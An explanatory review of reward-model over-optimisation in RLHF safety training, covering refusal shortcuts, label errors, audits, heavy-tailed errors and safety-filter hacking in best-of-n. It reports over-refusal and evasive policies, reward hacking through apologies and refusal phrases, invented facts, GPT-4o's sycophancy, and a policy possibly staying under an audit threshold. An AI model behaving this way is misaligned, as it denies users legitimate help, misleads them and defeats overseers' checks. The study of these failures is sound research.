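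The reward model therefore represents both harm and refusal, but this method cannot show how much each contributes to the score. GPT-4o's instructions listed both unsafe content and refusal as examples of the top rating, so the 32 features mix the two. To check that such features influence the score, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of one by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 ordinary ones.

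They also used the features to choose which training pairs to change, either reversing the labels of pairs whose preferred answer showed the safety features most strongly or removing pairs whose preferred answer showed them least. The table compares the resulting accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with the accuracy after changing the same number of random pairs.

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 1B model |
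|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% of labels reversed at random | 93.2% | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.5% reversed using the features | 83.1% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% reversed at random | 92.8% | 93.9% | 84.1% |
| 5% reversed using the features | 71.8% | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| 4% of pairs removed at random | 93.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| 4% removed using the features | 94.2% | 96.5% | 90.8% |

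Half a percent is only about 500 pairs. Reversing that many at random did no clear harm, but reversing the pairs selected using the features lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by 9 points. Its accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the chat score would have missed the drop.

The number of label errors is therefore a poor predictor of their effect. A few hundred consistent mistakes about refusals could matter more than several thousand careless ones. Removing doubtful pairs improved accuracy much less than reversing the labels on good pairs reduced it. The gain over removing pairs at random was one or two points, and the smaller model's accuracy varied by about that much between different settings of random removal.

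### What pretraining supplies where the labels are silent

When the labels leave a question open, the score depends on other factors, which can include the language model that the reward model was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models retain value biases from that language model.

Christian and colleagues gave ten leading open reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer. On average, five of the top ten answers from reward models built on Google's Gemma were words about relationships, such as "love", and none were about individual achievement or freedom. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words such as "freedom" and "success". The difference appeared even between reward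 models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, and also between the original Gemma and Llama language models.

To test whether labels would remove the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, they trained their own from one small model of each family, with identical data and settings. During training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another pair of reward models, trained by other researchers on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a clear gap, though their training method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model.

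More labels shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma, which partly supports the estimation view. However, few of those labels can have been about whether love is better than freedom.

In the two-feature example, training raises the weights on harm and refusal equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. Suppose their sum must reach 4. A network that starts with a weight of 2 on harm and 0 on refusal ends with 3 and 1, and a refusal beats a helpful answer to a harmless question 73% of the time. If the starting weights are reversed, the network ends with 1 and 3, and the refusal wins 95% of the time.

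Christian and colleagues did not test refusals or dangerous requests, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The effect could also be helpful, because a reward model may learn to recognise harm more easily if it is built from a language model that has already learned from the web what poisons do. A developer could choose the starting model with this in mind.

### How far developers can reduce the reliance

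The evidence that reward models give refusals a bonus comes mostly from safety data, and the bonus may matter little elsewhere. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes models that predict human preferences from measurable features of the answers, and reports that signs of refusal had a comparatively small effect. That result is hard to reconcile with a reward model that scores little except refusal. But averaging over many kinds of comparison could hide a strong effect in the few where only one answer refuses.

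Feng and colleagues weakened the shortcut in seven classifiers without retraining them. They identified the internal components that contributed to it and switched them off, which was between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered in each classifier. On their main test, errors caused by refusal wording fell by 79% on average. The classifiers' ordinary accuracy on harm barely changed, and they could still distinguish refusals from other answers.

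With the shortcut switched off, most of these classifiers detected slightly more harmful answers than before. They should have detected far fewer if they could recognise only refusals. This means they had learned to recognise harm, at least in part, and the shortcut was overriding what they had learned. Switching it off did not fully fix the classifiers, however, and nobody has shown that the same method works on reward models trained on comparisons.

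Another approach is to supply the missing examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes this for reward models biased towards surface features such as length. The method adds pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other, edited to have more of the feature, and labels the copy as worse.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built similar contrasts for models that reason before answering. These models generate answers instead of scoring them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models. The researchers hid one word of a harmful request at a time and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. They then had another model write harmless requests containing the most influential words. If "sedative" were one of them, a request might ask how a vet chooses a sedative for a nervous dog.

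They added these requests, with helpful answers, to the training data. They also trained the models to make the same safety decision when irrelevant features of the prompt were missing. In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced over-refusal by more than 58% and made the models more resistant to attacks.

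## Whether training turns rewarded cues into behaviour

A reward model that gives a bonus for refusing does no damage until training samples answers that receive the bonus and makes them common. How fast that happens depends on how often the starting policy already gives such answers and how much higher they score than other answers.

Suppose a share $p$ of a policy's answers to some prompt contain an apology, and these answers score $g$ points higher on average than the rest. As in Gans's example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. Let η stand for 1/β, so that η rises from zero as the penalty weakens. The share of apologetic answers then changes at the rate

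$$\frac{dp}{d\eta} = p\,(1-p)\,g$$

This growth rate is the covariance between apologising and reward. If $g$ is 1, the share of answers that apologise grows at a rate of 0.25 when half of them apologise and 0.01 when one in a hundred does. If $g$ is zero, the share does not change, however bad the habit is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this reasoning to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the direction of drift depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward.

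The formula also holds later in training if $p$ and $g$ describe the policy's answers at that point. A habit that did not raise the reward at first can therefore start to raise it once the other answers have changed.

### Harsh answers and stock reassurance

Anthropic's first policies trained on harmlessness labels recommended therapy too readily and often gave evasive answers. The workers who supplied the labels had tended to prefer evasive answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) then replaced those workers with a language model in *Constitutional AI*. For each comparison, they gave the model two answers and one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and had it pick the less harmful answer. They fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

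The new policies were almost never evasive. They discussed harmful requests and explained their objections. But with too much training, some answers scolded the user, and most answers to provocative prompts began to include stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One policy added such a line after explaining why no race is superior to another.

Changing the source of the labels removed one rewarded cue and introduced others. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and found that using all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using only one.

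They also changed how confident the labels were. If the labelling model gives answer A a probability $q$ of being the better one, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A leads by

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

points. A label of 99% asks for a lead of 4.6 points, and a label of 60% asks for only 0.4. When the labelling model reasoned before giving its verdict, it was nearly always close to certain, and the policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more. This limit may also have shifted the balance towards helpfulness, because the human labels kept their full strength. The researchers judged all these fixes by reading samples, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

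### One principle, with and without helpfulness labels

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) reduced the written principles to roughly one, to do what is best for humanity. They had a language model label 97,706 comparisons by this standard. They then used the resulting reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy that had already had some training in helpfulness.

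The policy was at its best around step 250, when human judges found it as harmless as a policy trained with the longer list of principles. After that it became evasive, and many of its answers began with "I am not designed to". One test question was what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school. The starting policy planned pranks. At step 250, the policy listed interesting and harmful uses of invisibility and recommended avoiding the harmful ones. By step 500, it declined to discuss invisibility and offered a list of support hotlines.

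A second policy started from the same point and trained on the same prompts, but its reward model had also learned from 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness. This policy did not become evasive, and it became more helpful and more harmless as it trained. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the missing helpfulness labels caused the first policy's decline. The comparison supports this explanation, but they also rounded the second reward model's humanity labels to yes or no, which could have had a separate effect. Later projects also take precautions against evasiveness. Kim and Kumar, for example, mixed harmless prompts into training so that the policy would not collapse into strict refusal.

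Whether the first policy became less safe depends on the measure. Its harmlessness rating in head-to-head comparisons fell late in training, because the judges were told to mark down evasive answers when both answers were harmless. A separate model, which rated the harm in each conversation from 0 to 4, rated the policy steadily less harmful throughout training. The policy probably kept getting slightly safer while becoming much less useful.

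### Apologies and profitable refusals

Some judges prefer an apologetic copy of the same answer, so apologies can raise a score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its reward models had accidentally learned to score answers with apologies highly. The policy trained against it apologised persistently, its reward rose, and the training run collapsed. The paper gives a single illustrated case without measurements, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

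They propose updating the reward model during training, using the policy's internal activity as an extra input. On general conversation tasks, this raised the reward model's accuracy from about 72% to between 77% and 79%. They did not report whether this method would have stopped the apologies.

In a more controlled test, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer risky and harmless questions about images, using rewards computed by fixed rules. One rule scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then compared the trained models with the versions from before training.

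| Reward | Policy size | Average change in quality (10-point scale) | Answers worse than before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours refusal | 32 billion parameters | −0.64 | 54.9% |
| Also checks the answer | 32 billion parameters | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With 2 billion parameters, the change was −0.98 under the first rule and +0.21 under the second. A larger policy therefore reduced the damage, but only the better reward turned the average loss into a gain. Policies exploited the reward more often when requests were on the border between safe and risky. Under the first rule, the judge classified 48.1% of the smallest policy's answers to these ambiguous requests as exploiting the reward, compared with 42.6% for clear requests.

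The amount of exploitation also depended on the training algorithm. In an extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned five points and every other answer lost one. Across three policy sizes, the judge found exploitation in 67–68% of answers after training with the RLOO algorithm and in 48–53% after training with GRPO. RLOO also reached a high reward sooner.

These policies ended up worse than they began, so quality can fall in safety training. But the researchers wrote the flaw into the reward themselves. A reward model trained on labels might have a smaller flaw, or one that takes more training to exploit.

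### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, let the flaws arise from training and then measured their effect on the policies' behaviour. The paper borrows its terms from economics, where "rent" is income a firm gets without producing matching value. In the paper, rent is proxy reward that is not matched by true quality.

The researchers used the average score of two gold models, each with 8 billion parameters, as a proxy for true quality. These models labelled pairs of answers to general prompts, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to the labels. One, built on the language model Qwen, reached 79.8% accuracy on new pairs after training on 3,000 pairs. Another, built on Llama, needed 20,000 to reach the same accuracy. The researchers trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each of these two reward models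 for 600 steps, and ran each of the four pairings three times.

To measure how much of the improvement was real, they put both rewards on a common scale, in standard deviations of the starting policies' scores, and defined

$$\text{capture index} = 1-\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

An index of 0 means gold reward rose as much as proxy reward. At 1, proxy reward rose but gold reward stayed the same, and above 1, gold reward fell below its starting point.

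At the end of training, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, so 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, and the rest was real improvement. When the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, gold reward rose from about 0.5 to about 1.7 standard deviations above the reference average, which implies that proxy reward rose by about 2 standard deviations. The Llama policies had the two highest indices. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policies' weaker starting point, which limited how much their real quality could improve.

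Gold reward stopped rising but hardly fell. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Nearly all the late gain in proxy reward was therefore rent, with no matching gain in gold reward. Across the pairings, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, although the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from their starting points.

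Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the KL penalty, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty only acted like early stopping. The new evidence for the penalty is limited, because in the one run with a much weaker penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations, which is within the range Wang and colleagues saw at the usual strength.

The gold models measure general quality, not safety, and the prompts are general too. The experiment therefore does not show that safety training would reach a similar plateau, although such a plateau would be reassuring.

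### Inventing answers and avoiding them

Wang and colleagues removed one habit at a time from the finished answers and scored them again to find out which habits produced the rent. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accounted for 35% of the rent when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of resources for about 5%. The policies had learned these habits during training. When the researchers picked the best of many answers from the starting policies, formatting accounted for none of the rent.

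Longer answers accounted for another 14–30%, though this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. When the Qwen policy was trained against the Llama reward model, its answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

The largest differences appeared in two further tests. One used ordinary factual questions, and the other used questions about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. An honest answer to the second set would be that the model could not verify them.

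| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Correct on factual questions | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
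| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details, and the policies trained against it answered nearly everything and almost always invented details. The Llama one gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and the policies trained against it typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

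Both policies already invented details most of the time, so the figures of 97% and 100% are less dramatic than they look. The Llama reward model had the larger effect. It sharply reduced invention but made the Llama policy almost useless for factual questions. That policy learned to avoid answering even though its training used no safety labels, so evasion in a trained model doesn't prove that safety labels caused it.

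Accuracy on factual questions fell in all four pairings, although average gold reward had risen. The general prompts rarely included unanswerable questions or false premises, so average reward on those prompts could hold steady while the policies got worse at handling such questions. Dangerous requests are also a small share of what people ask, so a developer who tracked only average quality could miss a decline in how a model responds to them.

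Wang and colleagues conclude that policies learn the behaviour that the reward model rewards. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty in the two starting policies' answers, and invention then increased, as these scores predicted. The Llama reward model's initial scores did not predict its effect. It showed no preference in the Qwen policy's answers and favoured invention by 0.56 standard deviations in the Llama policy's, yet both policies came to invent far less. Its preference for avoiding the question became clear only in the trained Qwen policy's answers. Few of the original answers had avoided the question, so testing the reward model on them could reveal little about what it would reward later.

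### A fault that earned nothing

The researchers used sycophancy to test the opposite case. They asked 300 factual questions, first neutrally and then with the user suggesting a wrong answer. Before any training against a reward model, the suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy, counting only answers that committed to either the right or the wrong option.

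The reward models scored answers that followed the wrong suggestion about the same as other answers, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations, while the gold models scored them 0.40 to 1.43 lower. Since agreeing with the user earned no extra reward, training did not favour it, and the effect of a suggestion stayed within 9 points of its starting value, as the covariance formula predicts when $g$ is close to zero.

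The match is only approximate. Each policy gave one answer per question, so the score differences compare answers to different questions, while training compares answers to the same question. The Llama policy trained against the Llama reward model also committed to so few answers that its result is very uncertain.

These errors arise mostly because the reward models' scores differ from the labels. The gold models that supplied the labels penalised wrong answers, but the small reward models failed to learn this. More labels helped, as the estimation view predicts. When the researchers selected the best of 64 answers, the average capture index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. It mattered little whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family. A reward model scored its own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations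 higher, but optimisation did not widen this advantage.

The experiment used models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning runs used only one reward model from each family. The contrast between inventing and avoiding answers may therefore reflect these two reward models more than Qwen and Llama in general. Some of the findings extend to larger models. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the use of formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training and stayed level in the final stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could check.

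### Checking a sample of the answers

If a better but more expensive judgement is available, a developer could use it on some of the answers during training. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. An unchecked answer received its usual proxy reward. An answer picked for an audit instead received

$$\text{gold reward} - F \times \max(0,\; \text{rent}-\tau)$$

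where $F$ sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the original answers met. Suppose an answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. Its rent of 1.5 is one point over. With $F$ at 5 an audit would give it a reward of −4.5, and with $F$ at 50 a reward of −49.5.

The researchers varied the share of audited answers while keeping the product of that share and $F$ at 1. A simple economic theory of punishment predicts that all such combinations deter equally well. Because training now used gold reward, they judged the results by how often two independent language models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original ones.

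| Training | Answers audited | Judges prefer the trained policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random audits, $F$ = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random audits, $F$ = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random audits, $F$ = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, $F$ = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |
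| Penalty for length | 0% | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 0% | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. A tenfold increase in the share of answers audited raised the judges' preference by about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. One likely reason is that a huge penalty on a few answers makes the training signal erratic. The penalties seem to have mattered more than the extra gold scores, since audits without penalties helped only a little.

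Targeted audits picked answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one. They had the best result of any partial audit, but were no more efficient per audit than random audits. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the audited share rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. The share of answers just below the audit threshold was also about 3.6 percentage points higher than under random audits. The interval for this difference includes zero, so it is only weak evidence that a policy can learn to stay under a predictable threshold.

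The last row gives a reason to be cautious about the gold reward itself. Using the lower of two reward models' scores raised the gold reward to 1.78, from 1.67 without audits, but the judges liked the answers less. The answers had grown to an average of 728 tokens, from 424 without audits.

In a safety audit, someone, probably an expert, would carefully judge whether an answer would contribute to harm. These runs produced about 307,000 answers, so auditing 5% of them would take about 15,000 judgements. A large developer could afford that many, and Anthropic's first batch of harmlessness labels had more, at 42,000 comparisons. But an expert who also thought raisins were a safe treat for dogs would confirm the error instead of penalising it.

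### User approval in ChatGPT

Wang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy would grow if training rewarded agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes something close to this. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

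The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A change in weighting can have this effect even if neither signal gets worse. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering answer and user ratings add two. If the ratings have a quarter of the weight and the primary signal has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.25 points. If each has half the weight, flattery raises it by 0.5.

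Tests did not stop OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic model. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, because the trial and the training reward the same fault.

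This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own product, and it does not measure how much each change contributed. OpenAI also suspected that changes to how the model used memory and fresh data contributed. The ratings were not safety labels, although OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

A more trivial fault is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

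The reward applied only with the Nerdy instruction, but during training the words also became more common without it, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples helped the words spread. Refusals could spread in the same way from dangerous prompts to harmless ones, which would produce over-refusal even if the reward model scored responses to the harmless prompts correctly.

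### Whether developers chose the caution

Over-refusal may not need such an explanation, since developers may simply have wanted cautious models and trained them to be cautious. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert recalls that Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Claude 2.1 apologised and declined a similar request. Many people attributed these refusals to "too much RLHF".

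Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training methods. In his view, the methods and the developers' data-collection guidelines together set a desired balance between safety and other abilities. Instructions given to the finished model also contributed. He notes that such refusals became less common as developers tried to prevent a narrower range of harms and got better at controlling the result.

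Much of the evidence on labels fits this account. Anthropic's workers favoured evasive answers when they were asked only to pick the less harmful one, and OpenAI reduced needless refusals by writing down the behaviour it wanted and rewarding it. A developer who considers one dangerous answer worse than a hundred needless refusals may also accept some absurd mistakes to avoid it.

Developers have repeatedly ended up with more cautious policies than they wanted. Mu and colleagues trained a policy that refused every harmless request in their evaluation, which they had not intended. Kundu and colleagues' policy gave reasonable answers at step 250 and evasive ones at step 500. The principle and the labels stayed the same between those steps, so a deliberate choice about caution cannot explain the change.

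Developers' choices probably explain much of released models' caution, and over-optimisation probably explains some of the excess. Lambert acknowledges that finished models can differ from what their developers intended. For Llama 2 and Claude 2.1, the refusal rate on harmless requests at successive points in training could help distinguish these causes. A high rate from the start would point to the guidelines and the data, while a rate that kept rising after harmful answers had stopped becoming less frequent would point to over-optimisation.

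## Whether low average error and a limit on drift are enough

If over-optimisation is an estimation problem, developers can control it by making the reward model more accurate and by keeping the policy close to its starting point, where the labelled answers came from. They usually measure accuracy as an average over a set of test pairs, and distance from the starting point as KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's answers. Rare answers hardly affect either average, but optimisation can make those answers common.

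### Accuracy on average and at the top

In Gans's example, the reward model ranked 92% of pairs correctly, but best-of-n still picked the worst answer once there were enough draws. Making such a mistake rarer only raises the number of draws needed. If the policy gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand draws and the reward model scores it highest, best-of-n chooses it 63% of the time with 1,000 draws and 99% with 4,600.

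Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get in general. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's answers. Best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was before, so the average squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε². The average size of the error is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

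On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.1 with a hundred draws and to 1 with ten thousand. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases the error comes within logarithmic factors of this limit.

Those are worst cases. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation in practice. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each served as the gold model with each of the other nine as its proxy, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared a policy optimised against the proxy with one optimised against the gold model.

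More accurate proxies generally gave better policies. The rank correlation between proxy accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that accuracy predicted the order perfectly. On safety prompts alone, it was 0.69 and 0.53. But proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Noise alone would not produce such differences. If gold reward and an independent error both follow bell curves, a proxy's accuracy $a$ on random pairs determines the real share of any gain in score:

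$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, half the gain is real, and at 90% about nine-tenths is. Wen and colleagues found proxies that did not fit this relationship. With one gold model, gold reward hardly fell as optimisation increased. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy.

How informative accuracy was also depended on the test pairs. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the better answer ranked near the top and the worse one in the middle. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more informative. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so agreement on those answers matters more. A safety test that pairs refusals with blatantly harmful answers would be of little help in predicting how a reward model ranks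 two careful answers.

### Large errors at a small KL divergence

Keeping the policy close to its starting point should help, because the reward model is more reliable on familiar answers. The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty only acted like early stopping, while Wang and colleagues said a KL penalty made gold reward level off in their experiment. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a small KL divergence can guarantee a good result.

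If the proxy reward is treated as the sum of true value and error, whether low average error and a limit on drift are enough depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The distribution of financial returns is an example.

Suppose errors above some large value $t$ have probability $q$ under the starting policy. If the policy raises that probability to $1/t$, the average error rises by about one point or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

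$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{t\,q}$$

The table gives the cost for three kinds of error. The error in the last column is heavy-tailed, with a $1/t^3$ chance of exceeding $t$.

| Error exceeds | New frequency | KL cost, bell curve | KL cost, exponential tail | KL cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.0 nats | 0.68 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 50 nats | 0.94 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 nats | 0.99 nats | 0.01 nats |

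When the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, getting a given gain in average reward from more extreme errors takes more KL divergence, but when the errors are heavy-tailed it takes less, approaching zero. A policy could therefore answer normally 99.9% of the time, give an answer with an enormous score the rest of the time, and have a higher average reward with almost no KL divergence. If true value has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error the proxy reward can rise without limit in this way while true value stays where it began. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

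The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the last row of the table, the starting policy gives an answer with an error above 1,000 only once in a billion tries. Wang and colleagues' training runs produced about 307,000 answers each, so a run of that size would almost certainly not sample one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow large.

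They also prove that if true value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise true value to any level. Under these conditions, extra optimisation does no harm, and a strict limit on drift mainly prevents improvement.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous, but the Llama texts are closer to what a policy would produce.

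Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. But the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. They say they could have obtained far more reward at the same divergence by selecting high-scoring ordinary answers.

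These reward models therefore appear to have light tails, which suggests their errors do too. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it may have missed heavier tails. Developers can also prevent heavy tails by bounding the score, as Meta did with a safety score between 0 and 1. But a bounded score can still rank the worst answer highest, as in Gans's example.

Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and true value are not independent, so training for high error may favour features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

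One of their examples shows how much it matters whether the error is independent of true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores every answer more than one standard deviation from the average exactly. To the scores of all other answers, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and have a light tail. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to answers within one standard deviation of the average, because a true value that high is much rarer than an error that large. However high the developer sets the required score, the chosen answers are on average less than one standard deviation better than the average answer.

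### A safety filter that accepts one bad answer in forty

In that example, larger errors on middling answers reduced quality. If the errors are larger on unsafe answers, optimisation can reduce safety. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this in a system with a separate safety limit. The system draws n answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward.

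If the filter were perfect, ranking the remaining answers could not make the result unsafe. An imperfect filter accepts some unsafe answers, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. The ranking can then choose these answers disproportionately often, which they call amplification.

Their toy case has three classes of answer:

- 39% are safe and pass the filter. Their true reward is 0.8, and the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2.
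- 1% are unsafe but pass. Their true reward is 0.2, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.0.
- 60% fail the filter, so their rewards never matter.

One accepted answer in forty is unsafe. On average, the reward model correctly scores unsafe answers much lower than safe ones, but its scores for them vary more. With enough sampled answers, the highest score among a few unsafe answers exceeds the highest among thousands of safe ones.

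| Draws | Expected safe answers accepted | Expected unsafe answers accepted | Typical top score among safe answers | Chance of choosing an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 39 | 1 | 1.23 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | 390 | 10 | 1.39 | about 69% |
| 8,192 | 3,195 | 82 | 1.51 | 99.96% |

The percentages for 1 and 8,192 draws come from the researchers' simulation, and the middle two follow from the same assumptions. At 8,192 draws, an unsafe answer needs a score above about 1.51 to win. That is 3.5 standard deviations above the average for a safe answer but only 1.3 above the average for an unsafe one. About one in ten of the 82 unsafe answers scores that high. The average true reward of the chosen answers falls from 0.786 to 0.200.

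More draws alone do not cause this failure. When Wachi and colleagues chose at random among the accepted answers, the unsafe share stayed near its starting value. When they gave both accepted classes the same error of 0.2, best-of-n stopped choosing unsafe answers by 32 draws. When the error for the unsafe class was 0.6, best-of-n chose an unsafe answer 69.7% of the time at 8,192 draws.

In general, the outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe accepted answers are more common at the very highest scores. If the scores of unsafe answers have a sufficiently heavier upper tail, the chance of choosing an unsafe answer approaches 1 as n grows. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are. Improving both models' average accuracy would only delay the failure to a larger n.

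### The same test with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested 714 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and the reward model from *Safe RLHF* ranked the rest. A different classifier, from the HarmBench project, judged whether the chosen answers were safe.

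With one draw, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 draws, the system returned an unsafe answer 13.4% of the time. This increase is far smaller than in the toy case, but it means that using 256 times as much computation gave a less safe result.

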